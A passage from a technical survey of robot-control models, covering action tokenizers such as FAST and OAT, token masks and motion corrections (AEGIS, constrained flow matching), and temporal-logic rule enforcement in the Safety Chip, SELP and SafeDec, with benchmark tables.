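If the hand's sideways command is 0.5 for ten steps in a row, on a scale from −1 to 1, the transform turns these numbers into one coefficient of 1.58 and nine zeros. FAST multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them, which gives 16 and nine zeros. Decoding returns 0.506 at every step, so the compression loses very little. FAST then lists the coefficients for all dimensions, slowest waves first. Byte-pair encoding, which many language models use for text, gives common runs of numbers, such as a row of zeros, a token of their own. One second of shirt folding shrinks from 700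 tokens to 53 on average, and one second of clearing a table with a single arm from 140 to 28.

Pertsch and colleagues combined FAST with π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that normally generates continuous motion. The version with tokens performed as well as the original and took a fifth of the computing time to train. But it took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of motion, compared with 100 milliseconds for the original.

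### Token sequences that don't decode

FAST's decoder needs a fixed number of coefficients, but the number each token stands for varies. In one configuration, a model that plans 16 steps in seven dimensions has to write tokens that expand to exactly 112 coefficients. Three tokens that expand to 60, 40 and 12 coefficients would decode, but if the last one expanded to 11, the sequence wouldn't stand for any motion. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) points out that nothing in a next-token policy restricts it to sequences with the right total.

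*ReAT* (2026), which proposes a different tokenizer, tested that 16-step configuration on 300 segments of a robot bucket-stacking task. Of the trained policy's 300 outputs, 263 failed to decode when tokens were sampled, and 251 failed when the most probable token was always chosen. All 300 token sequences made from the human demonstrations decoded, so the failures came from the tokens the policy generated.

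That failure rate can't be typical. In *TOAST*, Shirai, Motoda and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with FAST that completed 92.4% of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It could hardly have done so if five in six of its outputs were unusable. Still, the *ReAT* result shows that a poorly fitting policy can fail most of the time without a filter.

When decoding fails, the code in Hugging Face's *processing action tokenizer* prints an error and returns a chunk of zeros. On the scale from −1 to 1, zero is the midpoint of the range in the training data, so it doesn't always mean "don't move", although *ActionCodec2* (2026) describes the result as a stationary rest action. If the recorded shifts ran from −2 to 6 centimetres, zero would move the arm 2 centimetres per step. If the numbers were joint positions, the arm would move toward the middle of its range.

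The same paper repairs sequences of the wrong length by adding zeros at the end or cutting off extra values, and reports that this improves performance. The repair works because the last coefficients belong to the fastest waves and are usually close to zero. But it can't help much if the mistake comes early. One missing coefficient near the start shifts all the later ones by one place, so a value for moving sideways is used as a value for moving up.

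### A filter that makes exact change

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies*, built a token filter for FAST. They treat the task as making exact change with a limited number of coins. Each token v is a coin worth C_v, the number of coefficients it expands to. The limit is the number of tokens the model has time to write before the robot runs out of commands. In advance, the software fills in a table T, where T(i, c) is 1 if at most i tokens can add up to exactly c coefficients:

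T(i, c) = 1 if T(i − 1, c) = 1, or if T(i − 1, c − C_v) = 1 for some token v

During generation, the filter masks every token that would make it impossible to produce exactly the required number of coefficients. Suppose 7 coefficients remain, the model can write three more tokens, and the available tokens decode to 1, 5 and 20 coefficients. The filter allows the 5, because 1 and 1 can follow, and the 1, because 5 and 1 can follow. It masks the 20. Two tokens can't add up to 7, so the filter prevents the model from reaching a point where 7 coefficients remain and it can write only two more tokens.

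The filter guarantees that the output decodes and arrives on time. Lee and colleagues found that a model with this filter beat a comparable model that generates continuous motion. But their system also generated several motions in parallel and kept the most probable one, so the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

This filter, like the fruit-salad robot's, renormalises the probabilities after every token, which can distort the model's choices. Close to the limit, it may leave only tokens to which the model gave very little probability, so the robot may receive a poor motion even though the tokens decode.

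### Tokenizers without invalid sequences

Another way to avoid the problem is to design a tokenizer that can decode any sequence of tokens into a motion. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *OAT*, call this property total decodability. Binning has it as long as the number of tokens is right. Learned codes use one neural network to compress a motion into a few tokens and another to turn the tokens back into a motion. They also have this property, because the second network produces some motion from any input.

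OAT is a learned code whose tokens are ordered. During training, the software hides a random number of tokens at the end, so the first tokens have to encode the rough shape of the motion and the later ones the details. The model can therefore stop after any token and still produce a complete, if coarse, movement. *Latent Memory Palace* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer that also decodes sequences of any length.

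Shirai and colleagues trained the same base model with several tokenizers, on all the LIBERO demonstrations and on a sixteenth of them. Each chunk of motion had ten steps and seven dimensions. Their method, TOAST, uses the same transform as FAST but trains the model on several ways of splitting the same motion into tokens.

| Tokenizer | Tokens per chunk | Does every sequence of the right length decode? | Success, all data | Success, 1/16 of data |
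|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 70 | yes | 89.5% | 37.8% |
| Points on a smooth curve (BEAST) | 35 | yes | 91.5% | 37.1% |
| Learned codes (VQ-VLA) | 8 | yes | 82.8% | 31.6% |
| FAST as released | varies | no | 85.7% | 17.8% |
| FAST with a rebuilt vocabulary | varies | no | 92.4% | 34.4% |
| TOAST | varies | no | 91.4% | 42.8% |

Total decodability doesn't predict success in these results. A tokenizer that can fail to decode has the best score in each column, and rebuilding FAST's vocabulary changed the scores more than switching between most of the methods did. The comparison doesn't include OAT. Liu and colleagues report that OAT beat earlier tokenizers on more than 20 tasks, but *ActionCodec2* found that OAT's standard budget of eight tokens per chunk lowered performance.

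When every sequence of action tokens decodes to a movement, a filter that checks only form is of little use. It still helps if the action tokens share a vocabulary with words, as they do in OpenVLA. Mistakes also become harder to notice, because a learned decoder turns a garbled sequence into a smooth movement that looks like any other. FAST's decoder at least reports an error when a sequence decodes to the wrong number of values, and a designer can make the robot stop when that happens.

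### Models that generate continuous motion

Other robot models never write action tokens when they control the arm. Most of these use diffusion or flow matching, two related methods that start from random numbers and refine them into a motion. With flow matching, the model begins with noise in place of, say, the next ten actions. A network v looks at the noisy chunk A and the observation o and predicts how every number should change, and the software takes a small step in that direction:

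A ← A + Δτ · v(A, o)

The chunk is ready to use after about ten steps. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) takes a third approach and replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that produces the numbers directly.

Models without action tokens can't be masked, because a mask needs a finite list of options with a probability for each, and these models have neither. They also don't build the motion piece by piece, so there is no unfinished command to check for a valid ending. Their output always has the right shape, so every command is well-formed without a filter. But the formula doesn't keep the numbers within a range, so the software has to clip them.

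Continuous motion seems to be the more common design in 2026. Lee and colleagues' overview of the field cites three works on models that emit action tokens and seven on models that generate continuous motion. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) names both as usual choices. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists several recent models that use flow matching, which it presents as a faster alternative to diffusion. OpenTau's third-party code for π0.7 takes "noisy actions" as input, which suggests that this model works the same way.

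Some models use both action tokens and flow matching. According to *ActionCodec* (2026), action tokens are central to the training of π0.5, a successor to π0, but flow matching generates its motion in use, so a token mask would have no action tokens to act on. A token filter still suits the older design, used in SayCan, in which a language model only picks skills. Pertsch and colleagues consider that design less general because engineers have to build the software that carries out each skill.

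### AEGIS: the nearest safe movement

When a model has no action tokens to mask, software can correct the robot's motion instead. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AEGIS, a layer between the model and the robot arm that corrects unsafe movements while changing them as little as possible.

AEGIS first uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle. From the instruction and an image of the scene, the model picks the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model locates that object in the image, and depth cameras measure points on its surface. The software then fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and puts another around the gripper.

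The distance between the two ellipsoids, h, serves as a control barrier function, a quantity that stays at or above zero as long as the robot is safe. At each step AEGIS solves

minimise ‖u − u_model‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

where u_model is the movement the model asked for and u is the one the arm will make. The condition limits how fast the gap may close. With 5 centimetres left, the gripper may approach at up to 50 centimetres a second. With 1 centimetre left the limit is 10, and at zero it may not approach at all. If the model asks for 20 centimetres a second straight towards the carton from 1 centimetre away, AEGIS halves the speed. It leaves any sideways movement alone.

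AEGIS picks the safe movement closest to the original, whereas masking "pick knife" can send the robot to a different object.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the two start apart and each is fully enclosed by its ellipsoid. They tested AEGIS with π0.5 as the base model on SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks and has 1,600 episodes. When the arm could move the gripper but not rotate it, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. Success improved because π0.5 on its own often knocked over an obstacle that then blocked the target. With rotation allowed, AEGIS avoided collisions in 68.9% of episodes. The correction took 0.356 milliseconds per step.

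The remaining collisions are consistent with the theorem, because its assumptions often fail. The vision-language model sometimes identifies the wrong object, or the second model finds the wrong location. AEGIS also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud to remove stray ones, but some of the discarded points may belong to the obstacle. The theorem covers only the gripper and one obstacle, so the elbow can still hit something.

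Avoiding the obstacle can also take the robot somewhere its training didn't cover. Hu and colleagues saw the arm rise to unusual heights and then behave erratically. On the longest tasks, with turning allowed, AEGIS lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%.

### Correcting the motion while the model generates it

AEGIS sees one movement at a time, so it reacts late. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use the fact that π0.5 generates ten movements together. After each of the ten refinement steps, their software adds up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict where the gripper will be at each future moment. For every predicted position j, it computes Bⱼ, the distance to the obstacle minus a margin of 1 centimetre, and requires

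Bⱼ ≥ 0.1 · Bⱼ₋₁

The clearance may therefore shrink by at most 90% from one position to the next, so if it starts above zero, it never falls below zero. If the chunk breaks this rule, the software makes the smallest change to the movements that satisfies it. A collision predicted for the eighth movement can lead to a small detour in the second. The network then continues refining the corrected chunk, so it can adjust the rest of the motion.

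| Method on SafeLIBERO | Episodes without collision | Task success | Success on the longest tasks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% | 278 |
| AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% | 262 |
| Constrained flow matching | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% | 300 |

(The paper's abstract gives the gains over single-step correction as 6.3% and 19.8%. These are relative, and in percentage points they are 5.0 and 13.5.)

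The comparison favours the newer method because English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while their figures for AEGIS match those that Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. Some of the improvement may therefore come from perfect information about the obstacles. Running AEGIS with the same positions would show how much. Better obstacle information is a weaker explanation for the large gain on the longest tasks, since AEGIS already avoided collisions there in 79.6% of episodes but finished fewer than half of the tasks.

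Even with perfect positions, 17% of episodes had a collision. The method models obstacles as spheres, ignores all of the arm except the gripper, and assumes the gripper moves exactly as commanded. On one task with an obstacle near the target, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS, perhaps because the gripper's ellipsoid was too small for that object.

Two newer methods also build the constraint into training. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) enforces limits that depend on what the robot observes. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) needs only a program that classifies arm positions as safe or unsafe. This resembles using the same mask for choosing actions and for updating the policy, since the network trains with the corrections that will be applied in use. But flow matching learns from demonstrated motions, so this training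 alone wouldn't teach the robot to recover from the unusual heights to which AEGIS sometimes pushed it.

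## Rules about order and time in robot plans: the Safety Chip and SELP

The household robot's filter allowed the same 70 skills at every step, whatever the robot had done before. Such a filter can't enforce a rule like "do not handle food until you have washed your gripper", because whether the robot may pick up an apple depends on its earlier actions. The Safety Chip, from Brown University, and SELP, from Purdue University, are designed to enforce such rules. In both, a language model plans in whole commands, such as "walk to kitchen", and software checks the commands against rules in linear temporal logic.

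### One household rule as an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. Its basic parts are propositions, which are true or false at each step. Here "food" means the robot is handling food, and "washed" means it has washed its gripper. ¬ means "not". Gφ means φ holds at every step from now on, Fφ means it holds now or at some later step, and Xφ means it holds at the next step. φ U ψ, read "φ until ψ", means ψ becomes true at some step and φ holds at every step before that.

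The household rule could be written as ¬food U washed. This demands slightly more than the English sentence, since it requires the robot to wash at some point even if it spends the whole day dusting shelves. A weaker operator, W, drops that requirement:

¬food W washed = (¬food U washed) ∨ G¬food

The sign ∨ means "or", so the robot may also satisfy the rule by never touching food.

For plans that end, software can turn any such formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the plans that satisfy it (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026). The weak version of the household rule needs three states. The automaton starts in "unwashed" and stays there while the robot does unrelated things. Washing moves it to "washed", where it remains. Handling food in "unwashed" moves it to "broken", which it can never leave. "Unwashed" and "washed" are accepting states, so a plan may end in either.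 With the strong version, only "washed" is accepting.

To use the automaton as a filter, a designer labels each command with the propositions it makes true. Suppose the fruit-salad robot has the commands "pick apple", "pick plum", "open fridge", "wash gripper" and "done". Both "pick" commands are labeled as handling food. The software follows the prefix tree for the command and the automaton for the rule at the same time, so the mask on the first word depends on both.

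| State of the rule | First words the mask allows |
|---|---|
| unwashed | open, wash, done |
| washed | pick, open, wash, done |

In the "unwashed" state, the mask has to remove "pick" itself, because the rule forbids both ways of finishing the command. The automaton should move to "washed" only when the robot has washed its gripper, not when the model writes the words.

One automaton can track several rules, but the number of states may multiply with each rule added. Ten rules, each with two states in which it hasn't been broken, allow up to 1,024 combinations. A rule such as "visit the hallway at most three times" needs a state for each visit.

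### The Safety Chip: checking each action before it runs

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) add a monitor to a planner based on GPT-4. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into formulas, and an expert checks the formulas. To translate a rule, GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to things, and the software matches these phrases to known objects. GPT-4 then translates the rule with placeholders such as A and B in place of the phrases.

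The planner proposes one action at a time. Before the action runs, the monitor works out how the action would change each proposition and checks that the automaton could still reach an accepting state. If it couldn't, the software removes the action and prompts the planner again. Yang and colleagues argue that removing the action isn't enough, because the planner's probabilities are unchanged, so it will probably choose a similar action. The software therefore has GPT-4 explain which rule the action would break and adds the explanation to the planner's prompt.

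In one example, a Spot robot (a four-legged machine from Boston Dynamics) has to deliver a book under ten rules. After putting the book on the shelf, the planner writes "DONE", but the monitor rejects this because the robot still has to put some mail on the office table and visit the television. The monitor rejects the next "DONE" because the robot hasn't visited a statue. The robot passed through the hallway on its way to the bedside table, and one rule requires it to visit the statue after being in the hallway. The command "walk to bedside table" doesn't mention the hallway, so a filter that used only the names of commands would have missed this requirement.

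The researchers tested the system on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. In one set of tests, the rules covered only visits to rooms. The other set added rules about objects, and each home had about 105 objects. Success means the robot reached the goal, and safety means it never broke a rule.

| Planner | Rooms: success | Rooms: safety | Objects: success | Objects: safety |
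|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, worded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rates mostly confirm that the code works, because the same automaton determines both what the monitor blocks and what counts as a violation, and the simulator supplied the true state of every object. The 98% success rates are more informative because they show that blocking actions hardly interfered with the tasks. However, every task could be completed under its rules, and the prompt included a worked example with the correct actions for the task without rules.

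On the real Spot robot, with up to ten rules, the Safety Chip was again safe in 100% of runs and succeeded in 98%. GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt was safe in 34% of runs, and in none of those with more than five rules. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. The Safety Chip stopped without breaking a rule, while the other planners tried to finish the task and broke rules.

Newer models can follow written rules much better than these figures suggest. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested four models with five rules in their prompts, such as not moving when a person is within half a metre. In text-only sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, but GPT-4o-mini did so up to 13 times in a session. When the software summarised older messages to shorten the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's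 average rose from 3.8 violations to 7.2. These were small models, and the rules depended mainly on current sensor readings, so the test doesn't show how well the best models of 2026 would follow ten rules about order. Bajrami and colleagues still recommend using deterministic software to enforce any rule with a clear threshold.

### SELP: applying the rules while the model writes the plan

SELP changes the planner's probabilities instead of its prompt. In an example from *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a drone's planner has written "Goto" and gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04. It draws A, but a rule requires the drone to visit B first. The software sets A's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so B rises to 0.76 and D to 0.16, and the planner draws again. This repeats until the planner draws an allowed landmark. Each allowed landmark is as likely to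 be chosen as if the software had masked all the forbidden ones before the first draw, but the software only has to check the landmarks the planner draws.

The planner is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. A filter doesn't make plans efficient, so the researchers also fine-tuned the model on fast plans. To find these, they searched the automaton for plans that satisfied the rules, simulated them, and kept the fastest for each task. This produced 37,079 training examples for the drone and 29,037 for a robot arm.

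The tests of SELP covered 500 drone tasks and 500 robot-arm tasks, with one to five rules per task. The drone visited rooms in a building with three or four floors, and the arm moved coloured blocks from racks into boxes. A plan counted as safe only if it satisfied the whole specification, including the goal. It counted as complete if it achieved the goal, even if it broke a rule.

| Planner | Drone: safe | Drone: complete | Arm: safe | Arm: complete |
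|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, rules in the prompt | 37.6% | 78.2% | 30.8% | 66.0% |
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 91.8% | 73.2% | 86.2% |
| Search of the automaton, no language model | 84.6% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| SELP without the filter | 80.8% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| SELP without fine-tuning | 77.8% | 84.6% | 81.4% | 87.0% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 100.0% | 93.6% | 99.4% |

The filter raised the safety rate by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. It made the drone's plans 7.6% slower to carry out but did not slow the arm's.

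The Safety Chip's scores are well below the 100% in its own paper, partly because the two papers measure safety differently. Wu and colleagues count a run that reaches its time or prompt limit as a failure, even if the robot broke no rule. Their tasks also have far more complicated rules, whose automata average about 350 states.

The abstract of *SELP* reports that, for the drone, SELP improved on the best earlier planners by 10.8% in safety and 19.8% in efficiency. The safety figure is a difference in percentage points from the Safety Chip, but the efficiency figure matches a comparison with GPT-4. That comparison averages only over safe plans, and GPT-4's safe plans may have come from easier tasks. SELP's drone plans were about 25% faster than the Safety Chip's.

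### An allowed step into a dead end

A filter that removes only the steps that immediately break a rule can still leave the robot stuck. Suppose the fruit-salad robot must pick up the apple, and a second rule forbids using the tap after the robot puts a glove on its gripper. Each command works only once, the robot can't take the glove off, and it can't put the glove on while holding something.

| Situation | Commands that break no rule |
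|---|---|
| A: nothing done yet | wash gripper, put on glove |
| B: washed, no glove | put on glove, pick apple |
| C: washed, glove on | pick apple |
| D: glove on, not washed | none |
| E: holding the apple | done |

In situation A, neither rule forbids putting on the glove. But putting it on takes the robot to D, where one rule forbids washing, the other forbids picking up the apple, and "done" isn't allowed because the task is unfinished. Every token is then masked, so softmax divides by zero.

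Software can find such dead ends in advance by working backwards from E, where the robot can finish. It marks E, then B and C, because picking up the apple in either one leads to E, and then A, because washing the gripper there leads to B. No command leads from D to a marked situation, so the software deletes D and every command that leads to it. The mask in A now allows only "wash gripper". Every remaining situation has at least one allowed command, so the mask is never empty.

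The Safety Chip and SELP have much the same protection because they check whether an accepting state is still reachable, not just whether the next step breaks a rule. This matters in SELP's main example, where a drone must visit the blue, black and orange rooms, among others, but may not enter the black or orange room after it has been in the blue one. Flying to the blue room first breaks no rule, but the drone could then never finish its task.

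The repair works only if the software's model of the world is complete. Suppose no rule forbids using the tap with a glove on, but the tap has a touch sensor that doesn't respond to gloves. An automaton built from the rules alone still has a path from D through washing to the apple, so the check would allow the glove and the robot would get stuck at the sink. To catch this, the software has to combine the automaton with a model of the world that includes the tap.

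*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this for a world that is only partly predictable. In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second and up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but up to 6 litres could flow in over the next three seconds and overflow the tank. The filter, called a shield, therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

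The software computes this limit by treating the problem as a game against the environment. It keeps only the states from which some action leads to another kept state, whatever the water does. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action, as long as the real tank behaves in a way the model allows.

Sometimes this process also deletes the starting state, which means no plan can satisfy all the rules. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes a drone system that changes the specification in such cases. A solver identifies the conflicting parts, and a language model helps decide which requirements to relax. The system never relaxes the hard safety rules.

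### What blocking can and cannot enforce

"Never handle food before washing" and "close the fridge after opening it" are different kinds of rule. A robot that handles food with an unwashed gripper has broken the first rule, and nothing it does later can undo that. A robot can still satisfy the second rule by closing the fridge, however long it has been open.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. A rule is a safety property if every sequence of events that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. They prove that every rule about single sequences is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, and "until" is one of their examples. For the household rule,

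¬food U washed = (¬food W washed) ∧ F washed

where ∧ means "and". The first part forbids handling food too early, and the second promises that the robot will wash eventually.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about the future, so it can't ensure that a robot that opens the fridge will later close it. The robot may stop while the door is still open. Never letting the robot open the fridge would prevent this, but it would also block every plan in which the robot closes the door again. Safety rules alone have a weakness too, because a robot that does nothing usually satisfies all of them.

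The Safety Chip refuses "done" until the robot has fulfilled its duties, so any plan that finishes includes closing the fridge, but a plan may never finish. In SELP's results, 15.4% of the drone's plans never achieved the goal with the filter alone, and all of them did once fine-tuning was added. An unfinished plan does little harm if the software writes the whole plan before the robot moves, because the software can discard it. A robot that acts as it plans may already have left the fridge open.

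A rule that the robot must eventually do something becomes a safety property if it has a deadline counted in steps. If the robot must close the fridge within three commands of opening it, then after two other commands the mask allows only "close fridge". A deadline in seconds is harder to enforce because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can't stop time from passing. One rule that Bajrami and colleagues tested requires the robot to start sitting down within 10 seconds when its battery falls below 15%. Blocking other commands won't make a slow model respond in time, so other software has to issue the command to sit.

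Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, prove that monitors that can insert and suppress actions can also enforce some liveness properties. A robot's software could, for example, close the fridge itself whenever the planner tries to stop with the door open. But the proof concerns computer programs, where an inserted action reliably takes place, while a robot may be unable to close the door because a box is in the way.

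Ansarifard and colleagues instead train the policy to satisfy the rule, by turning the automaton into a training loss, L = αL_φ + (1 − α)L_D. L_φ is lower when the policy's sequences are more likely to satisfy the rule, L_D is the ordinary loss for predicting the training data, and α sets the balance between them. This works for liveness rules, which require something to happen eventually, and needs no model of the world, but it only makes violations less likely. SafeDec, by Kapoor and colleagues, applies temporal rules to a robot's continuous position but leaves out liveness rules.

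### Perfect enforcement of the wrong rule

If the translation from English is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong rule just as strictly. One worked example in Yang and colleagues' translation prompt contains such a mistake. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B. The next example has the same meaning and the correct formula. The same mistake in the household rule would forbid the robot from washing its gripper until it had handled food, and the monitor would report no violations.

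In the Safety Chip's tests with rules about rooms, safety fell from 100% to 84% when no expert checked the translated rules. Success also fell, from 98% to 76%, since a wrongly translated rule can make a task impossible.

SELP uses a vote instead of an expert. A language model rewrites the command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned model translates each version into 10 formulas. The software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence, so that different ways of writing the same rule count together, and picks the largest group. The table compares this method with Lang2LTL, an earlier translator.

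| Test set | Lang2LTL | SELP without voting | SELP with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSM (crowd-sourced) | 94.0% | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Cleanup World (crowd-sourced) | 88.0% | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| Drone tasks | 10.8% | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| Arm tasks | not tested | 87.4% | 95.2% |

Lang2LTL's drop to 10.8% shows that a good score on simple commands may not carry over to complicated ones. The drone and arm commands are somewhat artificial, because the researchers generated the formulas first and then had GPT-4 paraphrase English versions of them.

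Wu and colleagues argue that if a translator is right more than half the time, a vote among its outputs gives high confidence in the result. This holds if the translator's mistakes are independent. But in that case, a vote among 200 formulas from a translator with 88.4% accuracy would almost never pick a wrong one, and SELP still gets 2% of the drone commands wrong. The model probably misreads those commands in the same way most of the time, so more votes wouldn't help. If SELP's 98% accuracy applied to each rule separately, all ten rules in a task like Spot's would be correct only 82% of the time.

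Some sentences have no single correct translation. Under one rule in SELP's main example, a drone that visits the green room may visit the purple room or the blue room, but not both. SELP's plan visits purple, then green, then blue. This follows the rule if it covers only visits after the green room, but not if it covers the whole flight. The task requires the drone to visit all three rooms, so it is possible only under the first reading. The plan would still surprise a person who meant the second.

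Even a correct formula depends on what its propositions mean in practice. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the designer has identified every way to send a message. Similarly, if "food" becomes true only when the robot picks something up, the robot can push an apple across the counter with an unwashed gripper. In the Spot example, the robot must turn on the coffee machine before it picks up the book. The monitor lets it take the book after it touches the machine, so the software apparently counts a touch as turning the machine on. If the machine was already on, the touch might have turned it off.

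Yang and colleagues rely on experts to find wrong formulas, and cite research showing that experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. But most people who own a household robot can't read LTL. Schneider suggests testing the rule by running the automaton on example sequences, which doesn't require reading the formula. The software could show the owner two short plans, one in which the robot washes and then picks up the apple and one in which it does so in the opposite order, and mark which one the rule allows. The owner would then see immediately if the rule was reversed.

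## Masking by predicted motion: SafeDec and the problem of dead ends

The Safety Chip and SELP check whole commands, such as "walk to kitchen". Many navigation models instead choose one small movement at a time, so a filter has to predict where each movement would take the robot. SafeDec makes these predictions for models that steer a wheeled robot through a house. Kapoor and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

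Models of this kind choose from about 20 actions. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists those in one benchmark: six move or turn the base, eight move the arm, two control the wrist, and the others pick up, drop, or end a task or subtask. Each action is a single choice, so the filter needs no prefix tree. In these simulations, each base action moves the robot 0.2 metres forward or back, or turns it by 6 or 30 degrees.

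### Rules with distances in them

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces the true-or-false propositions of linear temporal logic with inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the stove is more than half a metre". It also lets a rule include time limits. G[0,160] means "at every step for the next 160", and F[0,150] means "at some step within the next 150".

One of SafeDec's test rules forbids the robot from entering any of N regions:

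φ = G(¬R₁ ∧ ¬R₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬R_N)

Here Rᵢ is true when the robot is inside region i. Other rules require the robot to visit one region before another, not to re-enter a region after leaving it, or to stay inside an allowed area.

Because the inequalities contain numbers, software can compute by how much a path satisfies or breaks a rule. This number, the robustness score ρ, is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if the path breaks it.

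| Part of the rule | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| a quantity must exceed a limit | the quantity minus the limit |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| G φ | the lowest ρ(φ) at any step |
| F φ | the highest ρ(φ) at any step |

Suppose a robot passes 0.5 metres from one forbidden region and 0.2 metres from another. Its score for the avoidance rule is 0.2. If it had gone 0.1 metres into the second region, the score would be −0.1.

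Scores in different units are hard to combine. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to grade finished runs of robot arms, with limits on contact force, tilt and the movement of nearby objects. A contact of 201 newtons exceeds a 200-newton limit by 1 newton, and a contact of 500 newtons exceeds it by 300. If a rule also limited how far an object may move, its score would be the smaller of a number in newtons and a number in millimetres. To make the severity of violations comparable, *SafeVLA-Bench* divides each one by a fixed scale for its type.

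### Masking an action or lowering its odds

At each step, SafeDec uses a simple motion model, called a unicycle model, to predict the robot's position after each available action. The model tracks the robot's position and heading. Moving forward shifts the position along the heading, and turning changes only the heading. For each action, SafeDec adds the predicted position x̂ᵢ to the path so far and evaluates the rule on the extended path.

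SafeDec has two versions. Hard constrained decoding masks any action whose predicted path breaks the rule:

zᵢ′ = −∞ if (path so far, x̂ᵢ) violates φ, and zᵢ′ = zᵢ otherwise

Robustness constrained decoding keeps every action but adds a bonus to its logit that grows with the robustness score:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + β · exp(α · ρ(path so far, x̂ᵢ))

The setting α controls how sharply the bonus grows, and β controls its overall size.

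Suppose the robot is 0.1 metres from a forbidden region, closer than it has been before. Moving forward would put it 0.1 metres inside the region, turning would leave it in place, and backing up would put it 0.3 metres away. The logits for these actions are 2, 1 and 0, in that order. The last column uses α = 1 and β = 10.

| Action | Robustness score | Model alone | Hard decoding | Robust decoding |
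|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | −0.1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.21 |
| turn | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| back | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Robust decoding makes the forbidden action much less likely, but the robot would still choose it about a fifth of the time. Kapoor and colleagues keep such actions available because the motion model is imperfect. An action that is predicted to break the rule by a centimetre may be safe, but a mask would rule it out.

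Turning and backing up get the same score because G takes the lowest value over the whole path, and the robot has already been within 0.1 metres of the region. Once the robot has entered a forbidden region, every longer path also contains the violation, so hard decoding, applied exactly as the formula is written, would mask all actions, including the ones that lead back out. An implementation needs a separate rule for this case.

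Kapoor and colleagues describe the ideal as the model's own distribution over whole action sequences, conditioned on the rule. Hard decoding differs from this ideal because it masks one action at a time, just as the fruit-salad robot's filter differed from scoring whole commands.

### Tests on three navigation models

Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec on SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer, three models that find objects in simulated houses from a request such as "find a mug". SPOC learned by copying shortest paths, and the other two also learned by trial and error. The researchers placed forbidden regions at random and ran 200 episodes for each combination of model, rule and method.

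They also tested a filter based on the Simplex architecture, an older design in which a simple, safe controller takes over when a more capable one is about to cause a violation. If the model picks a forbidden action, this filter replaces it with a default such as turning in place. Hard decoding instead lets the model choose among the permitted actions. The table gives the results for the avoidance rule, with rule satisfaction first and task success second.

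| Model | No filter | Fallback filter | Hard decoding | Robust decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 72.0% / 82.5% | 100% / 72.0% | 100% / 72.5% | 93.0% / 76.0% |
| Flare | 75.5% / 82.0% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 81.0% | 83.0% / 82.5% |
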